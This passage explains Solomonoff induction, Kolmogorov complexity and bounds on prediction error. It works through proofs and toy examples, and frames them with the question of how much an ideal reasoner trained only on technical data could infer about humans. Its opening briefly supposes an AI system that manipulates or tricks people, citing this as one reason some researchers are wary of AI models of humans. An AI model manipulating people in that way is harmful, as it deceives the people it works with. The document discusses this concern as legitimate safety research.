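# How much evidence an ideal reasoner needs: Solomonoff induction and facts about humans

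## The ideal reasoner and the question asked of it

Solomonoff induction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction. It describes an ideal reasoner that receives a stream of data, considers every explanation that a computer program could express, gives shorter explanations more weight, and combines their forecasts to predict what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat it as a gold standard for learning from data. Such a standard can be used to ask how much anyone could learn from a given body of data. For example, we can ask how much a perfect reasoner that saw only physics tables, mathematical proofs and circuit diagrams could work out about the people who produced them. Nothing in that material describes a person, but people chose which quantities to measure, which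 theorems to prove and how to label the diagrams, so it may contain some trace of them.

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to ask this question. Much of their work tries to make AI systems serve human values by having them learn about humans from stated preferences, approval or observed behaviour. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "human models" for what such systems learn, and for models of human thought more generally, and gives reasons to be cautious about designs that use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2019 Newsletter* summarises the paper as saying that safety researchers should start to prioritise approaches that work well without human models. One concern is manipulation, since a system that has learned little about people is less likely to trick them. A developer might try to build such a system by training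 it only on scientific and technical data, but whether this works depends on how much the system can infer about humans from that data. No real system can infer from the data what an ideal reasoner could not, except by luck or because its designers built the knowledge in.

### Bits of evidence

To say how much the data gives away, one needs a unit. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of observations, supplies one when it takes the form of odds. The odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B after an observation E equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable A makes the observation than B does:

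P(A|E) / P(B|E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E|A) / P(E|B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. The patient takes a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3:1, so it moves the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

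Likelihood ratios multiply, which makes long chains of evidence awkward to follow, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an article from a website of mathematical explanations, counts an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2:1 as one bit of evidence, so each bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. The positive test above has a likelihood ratio of 3:1, so it provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

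Suppose a detective has 1,024 equally likely suspects and ten clues. Each clue is a yes-or-no fact about the culprit (smoker or not, over forty or not) that any innocent suspect has a 50% chance of matching, independently of the other clues. The odds that a particular suspect is guilty start at 1:1,023. Each match doubles them, so after ten matches they are 1,024:1,023, or almost exactly even. They are no higher because, on average, about one of the 1,023 innocent suspects will also match all ten clues by chance. Ten further matches would raise the odds to about 1,000:1.

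The detective would do better with questions that split the remaining suspects exactly in half each time. Ten answers would then narrow 1,024 suspects to one, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, and doubling the number of suspects would require only one more answer. Soares (2016) distinguishes a bit of *information*, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question about which someone was maximally uncertain, from a bit of *evidence*, which always measures support for one hypothesis relative to another. By either measure, it takes roughly ten bits to pick out one possibility from a thousand, and roughly twenty to pick out one from a million.

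### Complexity as length of description

The detective began with a list of suspects and had reason to consider them equally likely. A reasoner that starts from raw data has no such list, and it cannot assign equal probability to infinitely many explanations, because each would get zero. Solomonoff's theory instead bases each explanation's starting probability on the length of its description.

Rathmanner and Hutter introduce the idea with two strings of a thousand digits. One consists of a thousand 9s in a row, and those few words describe it completely. The other is random. Calling it "a random thousand-digit number" does not describe it, since the phrase fits a vast number of other strings equally well; the only way to specify it is to write out the digits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, makes the contrast exact by using computer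 programs as the descriptions:

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

Here U is a fixed universal computer, which can imitate any other computer given a suitable program. For the row of 9s, K is the length of a short loop, and it is barely larger for a row of a million 9s because only the loop's counter grows. For the random digits, K is about 3,300 bits, because each decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits to record. Most strings are like the random digits, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. At any given length, fewer than one binary string in a thousand has a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string.

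The reasoner often already knows something relevant. The *conditional complexity* K(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when the computer also receives b as input. If a is one long, complicated block repeated many times, K(a) is large because a program must contain the block. But if b is a single copy of the block, K(a|b) is only the length of an instruction to keep copying it. If b is unrelated to a, K(a|b) is about the same as K(a). For the reasoner with its physics tables, b is the technical data and a is some fact about humans, so K(a|b) is the number of bits someone would still have to supply to specify that fact.

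All these lengths depend on the choice of computer, though within limits. Suppose two universal computers, and a program of c bits that lets the second run anything written for the first (an interpreter, in programmers' language). Put that interpreter in front of the first computer's shortest program for x, and the result is a program for x on the second computer. So

K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c

and c is the same for every x. The argument works in the other direction too, with another interpreter and another constant. Changing the computer therefore shifts K by at most a fixed number of bits. Next to a billion bits of data such a constant may be negligible, while for a short message it can matter a good deal.

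### Building the universal mixture

With K in hand, the reasoner itself takes four steps to build.

Solomonoff induction starts by treating every program for the universal computer as a possible explanation of the data, including absurd programs and programs that print nothing useful. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the computer can tell where each one ends.

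Second, the reasoner gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. Each weight is the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each bit, would produce that program. Because the programs are self-delimiting, the weights add up to no more than one, as probabilities should. The weights also allow description length and evidence to be measured in the same unit, bits. An explanation that is ten bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1:1,024 and needs ten bits of evidence to reach even odds.

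Third, the reasoner compares the programs with the data as it arrives and discards any program that prints something other than the observed data. Some explanations describe random processes and give only a probability for each observation. The reasoner multiplies the weight of each of these by the probability it gave to what happened.

Fourth, the reasoner calculates the probability of the next observation by averaging the remaining explanations' forecasts, counting each in proportion to its explanation's current weight.

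The *universal mixture*, written M, condenses all this into one formula. M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x, counting each program only up to the point where it has produced x. If x is a binary string, then as Solomonoff, in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, put the rule, the probability that the next bit is 1 equals

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

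where x1 means x followed by a 1. The formula mentions only programs with definite outputs, but it covers chance as well. Someone who is 60% sure that a cat sits behind a door, and otherwise expects a dog, has mixed two definite possibilities into one probabilistic forecast. Rathmanner and Hutter report the general result: a sum over definite programs and a sum over all computable random processes, each process ν with weight 2^(−K(ν)), agree up to a constant factor.

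*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses coin tosses to explain why M helps with prediction. M corresponds to assuming that fair coin tosses generated the program that produced the data. Short programs come up often under that assumption, and their output has regularities that a reasoner can learn. If the tosses had generated the data directly, every continuation would be equally likely after any history, and there would be nothing to learn.

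A toy example with four explanations shows how the procedure works. Their lengths are invented, and their weights are given in thirty-seconds, so a 2-bit explanation, which has a weight of 1/4, is listed as 8. The observed bits are 1, 0, 1.

| Explanation | Length | Weight at start | After 1 | After 10 | After 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 1 for ever | 2 bits | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates 1 and 0 | 3 bits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
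| Fair coin | 4 bits | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Repeats 101 | 5 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 15 | 14 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

The mixture gives the first bit a 93% chance of being 1, and it is. It then gives the second bit a 61% chance of being 1, because the shortest program still has the most weight. The second bit is 0, which rules out that program. The mixture now gives the third bit a 95% chance of being 1, and it is. For the fourth bit, the alternating program predicts 0 and the program that repeats 101 predicts 1. The weighted average gives 0 a 79% chance.

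In the lower rows of the table, "repeats 101" began with half the weight of the fair coin and ended with four times its weight. Each observed bit had a probability of 1 under "repeats 101" and one half under the fair coin, so the three observations supplied three bits of evidence, one each. The alternating program and "repeats 101" predicted the same three bits, so their odds stayed at 4:1 and would stay there for as long as their predictions agreed.

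### What Solomonoff proposed

In a 1960 technical report, Solomonoff used an earlier version of the formula, which assigned a probability of 2^(−n) to a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits (Gács and Vitányi, 2011, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*). The weights of all binary strings add up to infinity, so he added a factor that penalised length further.

Solomonoff published the full proposal four years later, in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). He reduced almost all problems of induction to continuing a very long sequence of symbols, and offered four models for doing so. One was equivalent to using Bayes' rule with starting probabilities that depend on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer produce the sequence. He had strong informal arguments that three of the models were equivalent, was unsure about the fourth, and acknowledged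 that he had few rigorous results. Part II applied the models to three problems. According to his summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he was most rigorous in treating a series of independent trials with an unknown chance of success, such as tosses of a biased coin. For this problem, the theory gave Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after s successes in n trials at (s + 1)/(n + 2).

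The cleaner definition of M rests on later work by the mathematician Leonid Levin. Solomonoff arrived at the measure of complexity as a by-product of his search for a way to predict, and Kolmogorov reached it independently out of an interest in information and randomness.

No computer can calculate M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print the observed data and which run forever without doing so, and no general procedure can settle that for every program. Computation can approach M(x) from below, but Gács and Vitányi conclude that the formula can serve only as an ideal to guide practical prediction. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi stresses that this single distribution can replace any computable choice of starting probabilities and yield almost the same predictions. It can do so because the mixture gives every computable process that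 might produce the data a weight above zero. In 1978 Solomonoff published a theorem that uses this weight to set a limit on M's total prediction error.

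## The theorem that bounds total prediction error

Solomonoff's theorem compares two predictors. The first uses the process that generates the data, called the *environment* and written μ, to give the true probability of each next symbol. The second is the universal mixture M, which starts with no information about μ. The probability that the data begin with x is μ(x). If the environment is deterministic, μ gives probability 1 to a single sequence. The theorem requires only that some program can compute these probabilities, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does.

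At each step the two predictors give somewhat different probabilities to each possible next symbol. Square the differences, add them up over all symbols and all steps, and take the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The result is the total prediction error, and it is at most

K(μ) ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The amount of data does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same after a thousand steps and after a trillion. A sum that stays finite over an endless stream of data forces the errors towards zero.

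Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restated his result for binary data and a normalised mixture, one whose probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to one. He counted only the error in the probability of a 1, so his limit is half as large, ½ K(μ) ln 2. When both predictors' probabilities add up to one, they differ by the same amount on 0 as on 1, so the sum over both symbols is twice the sum for 1 alone. Solomonoff credits Péter Gács with extending the theorem to the unnormalised mixture, with a larger constant. Hutter (2001), in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, extended the theorem to alphabets of any finite size.

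### The proof

The proof takes four steps and needs little beyond logarithms. Begin with the mixture written as a sum over all computable environments ν, each with weight 2^(−K(ν)). One of them is μ. No term in the sum is negative, so deleting every term except μ's can only make it smaller:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

M therefore gives any data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times their true probability. Rearranged and put into logarithms, this says that log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ). (The constant factor between this sum and the definition of M through programs adds a fixed number of bits to the bound, which the calculations below leave out.)

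This inequality holds for each sequence separately, with no averaging. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) expresses it as a bound on M's total excess logarithmic loss over a predictor that knows μ, for every finite sequence that μ can produce. Logarithmic loss is higher the less probability a predictor gave to what happened. The inequality can also be understood through data compression. A code built on a predictor's probabilities needs about log₂(1/probability) bits for the data, so a code built on M is at most K(μ) bits longer than one built on μ. Sending a description of μ first would also take K(μ) bits.

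Next, split the logarithm into steps. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it, and logarithms turn products into sums:

ln(μ(x₁…xₙ) / M(x₁…xₙ)) = sum over t of ln(μ(xₜ | past) / M(xₜ | past))

All the steps together can therefore contribute no more than K(μ) ln 2.

The third step connects these contributions to the squared errors. A single contribution can be negative, because M sometimes gives what happens a higher probability than μ does. Suppose the true chance of a 1 is 50% and M puts it at 70%. If a 1 comes, the contribution is ln(0.5/0.7), or −0.34. If a 0 comes, it is ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. The average under the true probabilities is 0.087, while the squared error, summed over both symbols, is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The average contribution, which statisticians call the relative entropy, is never smaller than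 the squared error. For binary data, with y as the true probability of a 1 and z as the mixture's,

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

To check this, hold y fixed and let z vary. Both sides are zero when z = y. The slope of the right side minus the left side is

(z − y) × (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4)

and the second factor is never negative, because z(1 − z) is at most one quarter. So the difference between the two sides shrinks as z rises towards y and grows again beyond it, and its lowest value is zero. For larger alphabets, Hutter puts the symbols that μ considers likelier than M does into one group and the remaining symbols into another, then treats the two groups as if they were two symbols. This grouping cannot raise the relative entropy, and the binary squared error it yields is at least as large as the original one, so the binary inequality covers the general case.

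Averaged over the sequences that μ might produce, the sum of the squared errors is at most the expected log ratio of μ to M, which is at most K(μ) ln 2. So the average squared error over n steps is at most K(μ) ln 2 / n. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses the same decomposition to conclude that Solomonoff induction solves the prediction problem once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

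### Environments without chance

In a deterministic environment, μ gives the true symbol a probability of 1 at every step, so M's error is the amount by which its own probability for that symbol falls short of 1. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) shows that these errors add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 without being squared, since 1 − z is never more than −ln z. They don't need to be averaged either, because only one sequence is possible.

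Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a more elementary argument that limits the number of wrong guesses. At the start, the weights of all explanations add up to at most 1. The weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)), and it never shrinks, because μ gives probability 1 to everything that happens. Whenever M gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less, at most half of the explanations' combined weight is on that symbol, and the rest is removed when the symbol arrives. After k such steps, at most 2^(−k) remains. This must still include μ's weight, so k cannot exceed K(μ). If M always guesses the symbol to which it gives the highest probability, it can be wrong only at such a step, so it makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses.

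The earlier example with four explanations shows the halving. Suppose "repeats 101" is the true explanation, so the fourth bit is a 1. The weights are again in thirty-seconds.

| True bit | Probability from the mixture | Log ratio, in bits | Total weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 15 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.10 | 14 |
| 0 | 39% | 1.35 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.07 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.22 | 1.125 |

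The true hypothesis, "Repeats 101", keeps a weight of 1 throughout, so the total weight, which starts at 15, can never fall below 1. Each wrong guess at least halves the total, and 15 can be halved only log₂ 15, or about 3.9, times before it reaches 1, so the mixture can guess wrongly at most three times. It guesses wrongly at the second and fourth bits. The total is then 1.125, and another halving would take it below 1, so the mixture never guesses wrongly again.

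### An environment of a thousand bits

An environment with K(μ) = 1,000 has a shortest program of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about the size of a 125-character sentence. If the environment is deterministic, M gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, however long the data are.

The limit is looser for a random binary environment, where the expected total squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most ½ × 1,000 × 0.693, or about 347. Each step at which M's probability differs from the true one by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700. For differences above 0.01, the limit is about 3.5 million. These limits apply to averages, so an unlucky run of data can exceed them, but the chance of more than 347,000 differences above 0.1 is below one in ten.

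The limit is about 35 times higher than in the deterministic case because a modest error in M's probabilities takes many observations to detect. When M guesses wrong in a deterministic environment, it has assigned the true symbol a probability of one half or less, so the observation provides at least one bit of evidence for μ. If M assigns heads a probability of 60% when the coin is fair, each toss provides only about 0.03 bits on average, so it takes over thirty tosses to gather one bit.

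### Error as evidence

The log ratio in the proof also measures evidence. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of μ, its share of the total weight after the data x have arrived, is

2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) / M(x)

The logarithm of the posterior, in bits, equals the log ratio of μ to M minus K(μ). So the log ratio, which limits the mixture's accumulated error, also measures the evidence that the data have provided for μ against the mixture. The posterior reaches one half when the log ratio reaches K(μ) − 1 bits, which is 999 bits for the environment above. Because no posterior can exceed 1, the log ratio can never exceed K(μ). This is another way to derive the first step of the proof. In the table, the log ratio for "repeats 101" reached 3.74 of a possible 3.91 bits, raising its posterior from 1/15 to 89%.

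The evidence for a true hypothesis μ over the mixture has a ceiling because μ is one of the mixture's components. As μ's share grows, the mixture's forecasts move towards μ's, and new observations distinguish the two less and less. The evidence for a true hypothesis over a fixed rival has no such ceiling. If a coin is two-headed, for example, each toss adds one bit of evidence for the two-headed hypothesis over the fair-coin hypothesis.

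The theorem also doesn't guarantee that μ's posterior will ever reach one half. If a simpler environment makes the same predictions as μ on all the data that arrive, their odds never change and the log ratio levels off below K(μ) − 1. M still predicts as well as μ does. On average, the data favour μ over the mixture only at steps where their forecasts differ, so a reasoner can predict almost perfectly without ever identifying the true explanation. If some fact about the people who compiled a physics table made no difference to any forecast of the table's entries, a reasoner could predict the entries well without knowing that fact.

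### From probabilities to decisions

We often need accurate probabilities only to choose an action or predict a single outcome. Solomonoff's 1978 bound limits the sum of the squared errors in M's probabilities, but errors that shrink like 1/n add up to infinity even though their squares have a finite sum. Hutter pointed out in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the bound alone would therefore allow M to make infinitely many wrong predictions in an environment where a predictor that knew μ made only finitely many, and he proved that this cannot happen.

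*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a bound for predictors that must name one symbol at each step and choose the one they consider most probable. Let E be the expected number of wrong guesses by a predictor that knows μ, and let S be M's total squared error, summed over all symbols. M's expected number of wrong guesses exceeds E by at most

S + √(4ES + S²)

For the environment of 1,000 bits, S is at most 693. If the informed predictor makes a million wrong guesses through chance alone, M makes at most about 53,000 more, an excess of roughly 5%. If the informed predictor makes a hundred million, the excess is at most about 527,000, or roughly 0.5%. The excess can keep growing with the data, but as a proportion of the informed predictor's errors it goes to zero.

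The same paper extends the bound to any loss between 0 and 1, with the total relative entropy in place of S. Hutter's example is a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss once the chance of rain exceeds 12.5%, so a forecaster who gets the more probable weather right can still make poor decisions. The bound covers such cases because it compares the losses directly. It assumes that the action does not affect later data, as taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, so it does not cover the many actions that change what an agent observes next.

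Hutter also calculates how long it takes to profit from a game. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. The dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as using the first die whenever the next digit of π is 7. A player stakes $3 on a colour and receives $5 if it comes up. Someone who knew the rule would win two thirds of the time and make 33 cents a round on average. Hutter shows that a player who bets by the universal mixture has a positive expected profit after at most 330 × K(μ) ln 2 rounds. If K(μ) is 10 bits, this is about 2,300 rounds, and if it is 1,000 bits, about 229,000. His informal explanation for the large factor is that the average profit of 33 cents is small compared with outcomes that vary by $5, so reading one bit reliably through that much noise takes about (5 ÷ ⅓)², or 225, repetitions.

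### Why no predictor can do much better

For most environments, even a cleverer method than Solomonoff's could not make far fewer mistakes, as a counting argument shows. Suppose a set contains 2^n binary sequences, and each possible opening of n bits occurs exactly once. Whatever a deterministic predictor guesses at each of the first n steps, one sequence in the set makes all n guesses wrong. A mixture that gives all 2^n sequences equal weight makes at most n wrong guesses, by the halving argument, so its worst case is as good as any predictor's.

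Bad cases are also common. With n = 1,000, each sequence in the set gives a predictor a different pattern of right and wrong guesses. Any predictor therefore makes 500 wrong guesses on average, and it makes fewer than 450 on fewer than one sequence in a thousand. Almost none of these sequences has a description much shorter than 1,000 bits, so the number of mistakes is of the same order as K(μ) for nearly all of them. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, concludes more generally that errors of order K(μ) are unavoidable for most environments. Chernov and colleagues explain that a binary observation can reveal at most one bit about the environment, and there are K(μ) bits to learn. A larger alphabet does not improve the bound without further assumptions. A symbol from an alphabet of 256 could reveal eight bits, which would make the limit eight times lower,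 but an environment might use only two of the 256 symbols.

The mixture's weights leave little room for improvement either. Suppose a designer replaces 2^(−K(ν)) with some other computable set of weights, w. The proof goes through as before, with log₂(1/w(μ)) in place of K(μ), and for a particular μ this may be much smaller. However, w also provides a way to describe μ: give the program that computes the weights, then a codeword for μ of about log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. The shortest description of μ cannot be longer than this one, so up to a constant

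K(μ) ≤ log₂(1/w(μ)) + K(w)

The new weights can therefore lower the bound by at most K(w) bits, the length of the program that computes them. If the designer gives μ a weight of one half, the bound drops from K(μ) bits to one, but a program for those weights has to contain μ. The designer has then supplied knowledge that the reasoner would otherwise have to learn from data. Solomonoff makes a similar point about the choice of universal computer. A researcher can build useful concepts into the machine so that short codes stand for them. Environments that involve these concepts then have shorter descriptions, and the reasoner makes fewer errors in predicting them.

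Hutter also proves that, for any choice of weights, no predictor can do better than a Bayesian mixture in one of the environments the mixture covers without doing worse in another.

### Conditions on the bound

The true environment need not be exactly computable. If the relative entropy between it and a computable environment is at most c over the whole sequence, the bound for the computable environment still holds with c added.

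The mixture has to be exact, or very nearly so, for the guarantee to hold. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that differ from the universal mixture by a relative entropy of at most η. For infinitely many environments, the worst of these predictors has a total squared error of at least the order of K(μ) + η 2^(K(μ)). With K(μ) = 1,000, the factor 2^(K(μ)) has 302 digits, so even a minute η could ruin the guarantee. This is because the relative entropy weights the difference at each history by that history's probability under the mixture. A history that is certain under μ may have a probability of only about 2^(−K(μ)) under the mixture, so an approximation can be badly wrong there while adding very little to the relative entropy.

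Finally, μ has to account for all of the data. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) studies sequences in which a program fixes only some of the bits. In 00 11 00 00 11, for instance, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the first bit of each pair may follow no rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that M's errors on the predictable bits still tend to zero. But the paper's limit on the sum of the squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, whereas Solomonoff's limit grows in proportion to K(μ). If the free bits came from fair coin tosses, a short program could describe both the tosses and the repetition, and Solomonoff's limit would apply. If they come from something more complicated, K(μ) also includes the length of a description of that source, even when only the pattern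 is of interest.

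## When the errors come, and on which facts

Solomonoff's theorem limits only the sum of M's errors, so M can still make large errors at particular times or about particular facts. If the 1,000-bit deterministic environment described earlier produces a trillion symbols, M guesses at most 1,000 of them wrong, or one in a billion. But if only 500 of the symbols depend on a fact someone cares about, the theorem allows M to be wrong about all 500. The errors could also come at the start or after 900 billion symbols. Hutter notes that bounds on total error don't guarantee how accurate the next prediction will be after any fixed number of observations.

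With narrower statistical models, we can calculate in advance how accurate an estimate will typically be. For independent tosses of one coin, for example, the typical error after n tosses is proportional to 1/√n. We can't make a comparable calculation for M, because its mixture includes environments whose behaviour changes at any time a program can specify.

### A surprise after a long run

An environment that prints l zeros and then ones for ever needs a program that specifies l and little else, so K(μ) is about K(l). For a typical l near a million, K(l) is between 20 and 30 bits, ignoring the constant that depends on the computer.

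As the zeros arrive, M becomes more and more confident that the next symbol will be a zero. To find the probability it gives to the first 1, begin with the program that prints zeros for ever. This program is short and never loses weight during the run, so M(l zeros) stays above a fixed constant however large l is. Next, consider the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on. No sequence can begin with two of them, so their probabilities under M add up to at most one. As in the argument about alternative weights, these probabilities give each possible l a codeword of about log₂(1/probability) bits. The shortest description of l cannot be much longer than its codeword, so M's probability for l zeros followed by a 1 is at most about 2^(−K(l)). Dividing by the probability of the l zeros gives, up to a constant factor,

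M(1 | l zeros) = 2^(−K(l))

If K(l) is 25 bits, M assigns a probability of about one in 34 million to a 1 at step l + 1. It therefore predicts another 0 with near certainty, but the actual bit is a 1.

The total bound still holds. M incurs about K(l) bits of logarithmic loss at the surprise, which is nearly the whole bound for this environment. Only a constant number of bits remains for all later steps, so M soon predicts the ones. The halving argument would have permitted about 25 separate wrong guesses, but here a single very confident wrong guess accounts for almost all the permitted loss. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the true explanation and "zeros for ever" predicted every zero equally well.

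Hutter derived a general bound for single steps, which he calls weak. Let x be the first n symbols of a sequence, and let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. For binary data, and up to constant factors, the probability that M gives to the wrong symbol at step n lies between

2^(−K(n)) and 2^(2Km(x) − K(n))

The lower limit holds because every program that fits the data has a longer variant for each step n, which runs the original program for n − 1 symbols, prints a different symbol at step n and halts. Specifying n takes K(n) extra bits, so the variants for step n have at least about 2^(−K(n)) of the weight, whatever the data have been.

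The upper limit is usually too high to be useful. In an environment of 1,000 bits, Km(x) can be as large as 1,000, and the limit then falls below 1 only once K(n) exceeds 2,000. For K(n) to be that large, n must have nearly 600 digits.

For a very simple sequence, the two limits agree. After a long run of ones, M's probability for a zero at step n is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, which is similar to what Laplace's rule gives. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, and he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at one in 1,826,215.

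M's probabilities fall less smoothly than Laplace's because K(n) depends on how easily n can be described. The number 2^20, or 1,048,576, has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, so M assigns a higher probability to a break in the pattern at that step than at most nearby steps. Hutter calls such steps "magic numbers" and defends them in part, pointing out that engineers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The probabilities of a break sum to at most a constant over all steps, so M cannot assign a high probability to a break at many steps where none occurs. A reasoner that did not know when the sequence began would have to average over the sequence's possible lengths, which would smooth out the peaks.

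### What past data do for future errors

Someone who already has a body of data x cares about the errors still to come. If x contains most of the information needed to specify μ, few errors should remain, so one might expect K(μ|x) to take the place of K(μ) in the bound. Chernov and colleagues proved that this is nearly right. After l symbols of data x, the expected sum of M's future squared errors is, up to a constant, at most

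(K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2

The extra term K(l) is the complexity of the data's length. It grows slowly and is at most about 50 bits for a trillion symbols.

In the proof, this term comes from the need to specify l. For each l, the proof defines a predictor that copies M for the first l symbols and then restarts with new weights, giving each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν|x)). From then on, its logarithmic loss exceeds that of predicting with μ itself by at most K(μ|x) bits. M includes this restarting predictor, but a program for it must contain l, so its weight in M is about 2^(−K(l)). M can therefore lose up to K(l) bits more than the restarting predictor.

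The run of zeros shows that the term cannot be dropped. A program that receives the l zeros as input can count them and output "l zeros, then ones", so K(μ|x) is a small constant. Yet M loses about K(l) bits on the next symbol. Counting works only because the input stops at l. A predictor that reads a growing sequence passes through every length, so it cannot infer the next symbol from the current length. Just before the switch, the posterior weight of the true explanation is still only about 2^(−K(l)), so the reasoner has not identified μ, even though μ has a short description given the data.

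Chernov and colleagues then proved a bound without K(l) by changing both terms. In their new complexity, K*(μ|x), a program that outputs μ from the data x must also output μ from any continuation of x. Counting zeros no longer qualifies as a description, because one more zero would change the answer. Unlike the ordinary conditional complexity, K*(μ|x) cannot increase as data accumulate.

In place of the length, their new bound uses the *randomness deficiency* of the data,

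d = log₂(M(x) / μ(x))

which measures how untypical the data are of the environment that produced them. Suppose a fair coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. The true probability of this run is 2^(−1,000), while M gives it a probability above a fixed constant, so d is close to 1,000. M would then predict another head with great confidence, although the true chance is still 50%. Solomonoff's bound tolerates such cases because they are so rare that they hardly affect the average, but a bound that starts from the data actually observed has to allow for them. The new limit on the expected future error, again up to a constant and with d rounded up, is

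(K*(μ|x) + K(d)) ln 2

For data typical of μ, the second term stays bounded however long the data become.

An environment that forever repeats a block of n zeros followed by a single 1 illustrates the improvement. After the first block, the length-based bound allows about K(n) bits of future loss. Under the new definition, K*(μ|x) is a constant, because a program can find n by counting the zeros before the first 1, and no later data would change its answer. The deficiency is about −K(n), which takes only K(K(n)) bits to describe. For a typical n near a million, the bound on future loss falls from between 20 and 30 bits to fewer than 10, ignoring constants.

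### How much one observation can carry

Chernov and colleagues illustrate the value of past data with an environment that shows the same picture again and again. The picture has 512 by 512 pixels, and the environment's designer chose each pixel's colour at random from 256³ options. Each of the 262,144 pixels takes 24 bits to specify, so the shortest description of the picture is about 6.3 million bits long. The total bound therefore allows M about 6.3 million errors, where each prediction is a whole picture.

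Any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times, and the bound on future errors is consistent with this. Once M has seen the picture, K(μ|x) is the length of an instruction to keep repeating it, and K(l) is K(1), so both are constants. The first picture adds at most 2 to the total squared error, so M's total error is at most a constant independent of the picture's size. Photographs of real scenes have more structure than random pixels, so their descriptions may be ten to a hundred times shorter, but the total bound is still far too pessimistic for them.

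The bounds differ so much because the total bound allows for observations that reveal only one bit each, whereas a single picture reveals 6.3 million. The first picture leaves only about 2^(−6,300,000) of the remaining weight, instead of half. If M received the same picture one bit at a time, it would predict about half of the bits wrongly, or some 3.1 million, before the repetition began. The number of errors therefore depends on how the data are divided into observations, even though the information to be learned is the same.

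Past data can also contain the answer in a less obvious form. Suppose the first 1,000 bits are an incompressible program for the digits of π, and the digits follow. The total bound allows about 1,000 bits of loss. After the program ends, the length-based bound allows only K(1,000) bits of further loss, or about 17 bits plus a constant. M includes the hypothesis that the first 1,000 bits are a program and the rest is its output, and the 17 bits specify where the program ends.

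Feedback can also carry much less than one bit. Suppose M never sees the picture and learns only whether its guess was right. Each wrong guess rules out only one picture, so in the worst case M has to try them all. The number of errors can be about 2^(K(μ)), which has 1.9 million digits for the random picture.

A four-digit door code is a smaller example of the same contrast. There are 10,000 possible codes, so learning the right one takes about 13.3 bits. Someone who sees it typed once gets all 13.3 bits. Someone who can only try codes at the door may fail 9,999 times, and the first failure provides about 0.00014 bits. If they could ask questions that split the remaining codes in half, as the detective does, fourteen answers would be enough.

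If M's data eventually includes the picture, the exponential limit falls to 2^(K(μ|x)), again a constant. In general, though, the exponent also includes the extra term K(l) for the length l of the data. This term is negligible when added to a bound, but in the exponent it multiplies the limit by 2^(K(l)), which is usually at least as large as l.

Exponential limits on errors also appear when a predictor follows only one explanation at a time, as practical methods based on the shortest description of the data often do. An error that would remove at least half of the mixture's weight may rule out only the explanation this predictor was using, and the next one may fail just as soon.

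### Predicting only some of the data

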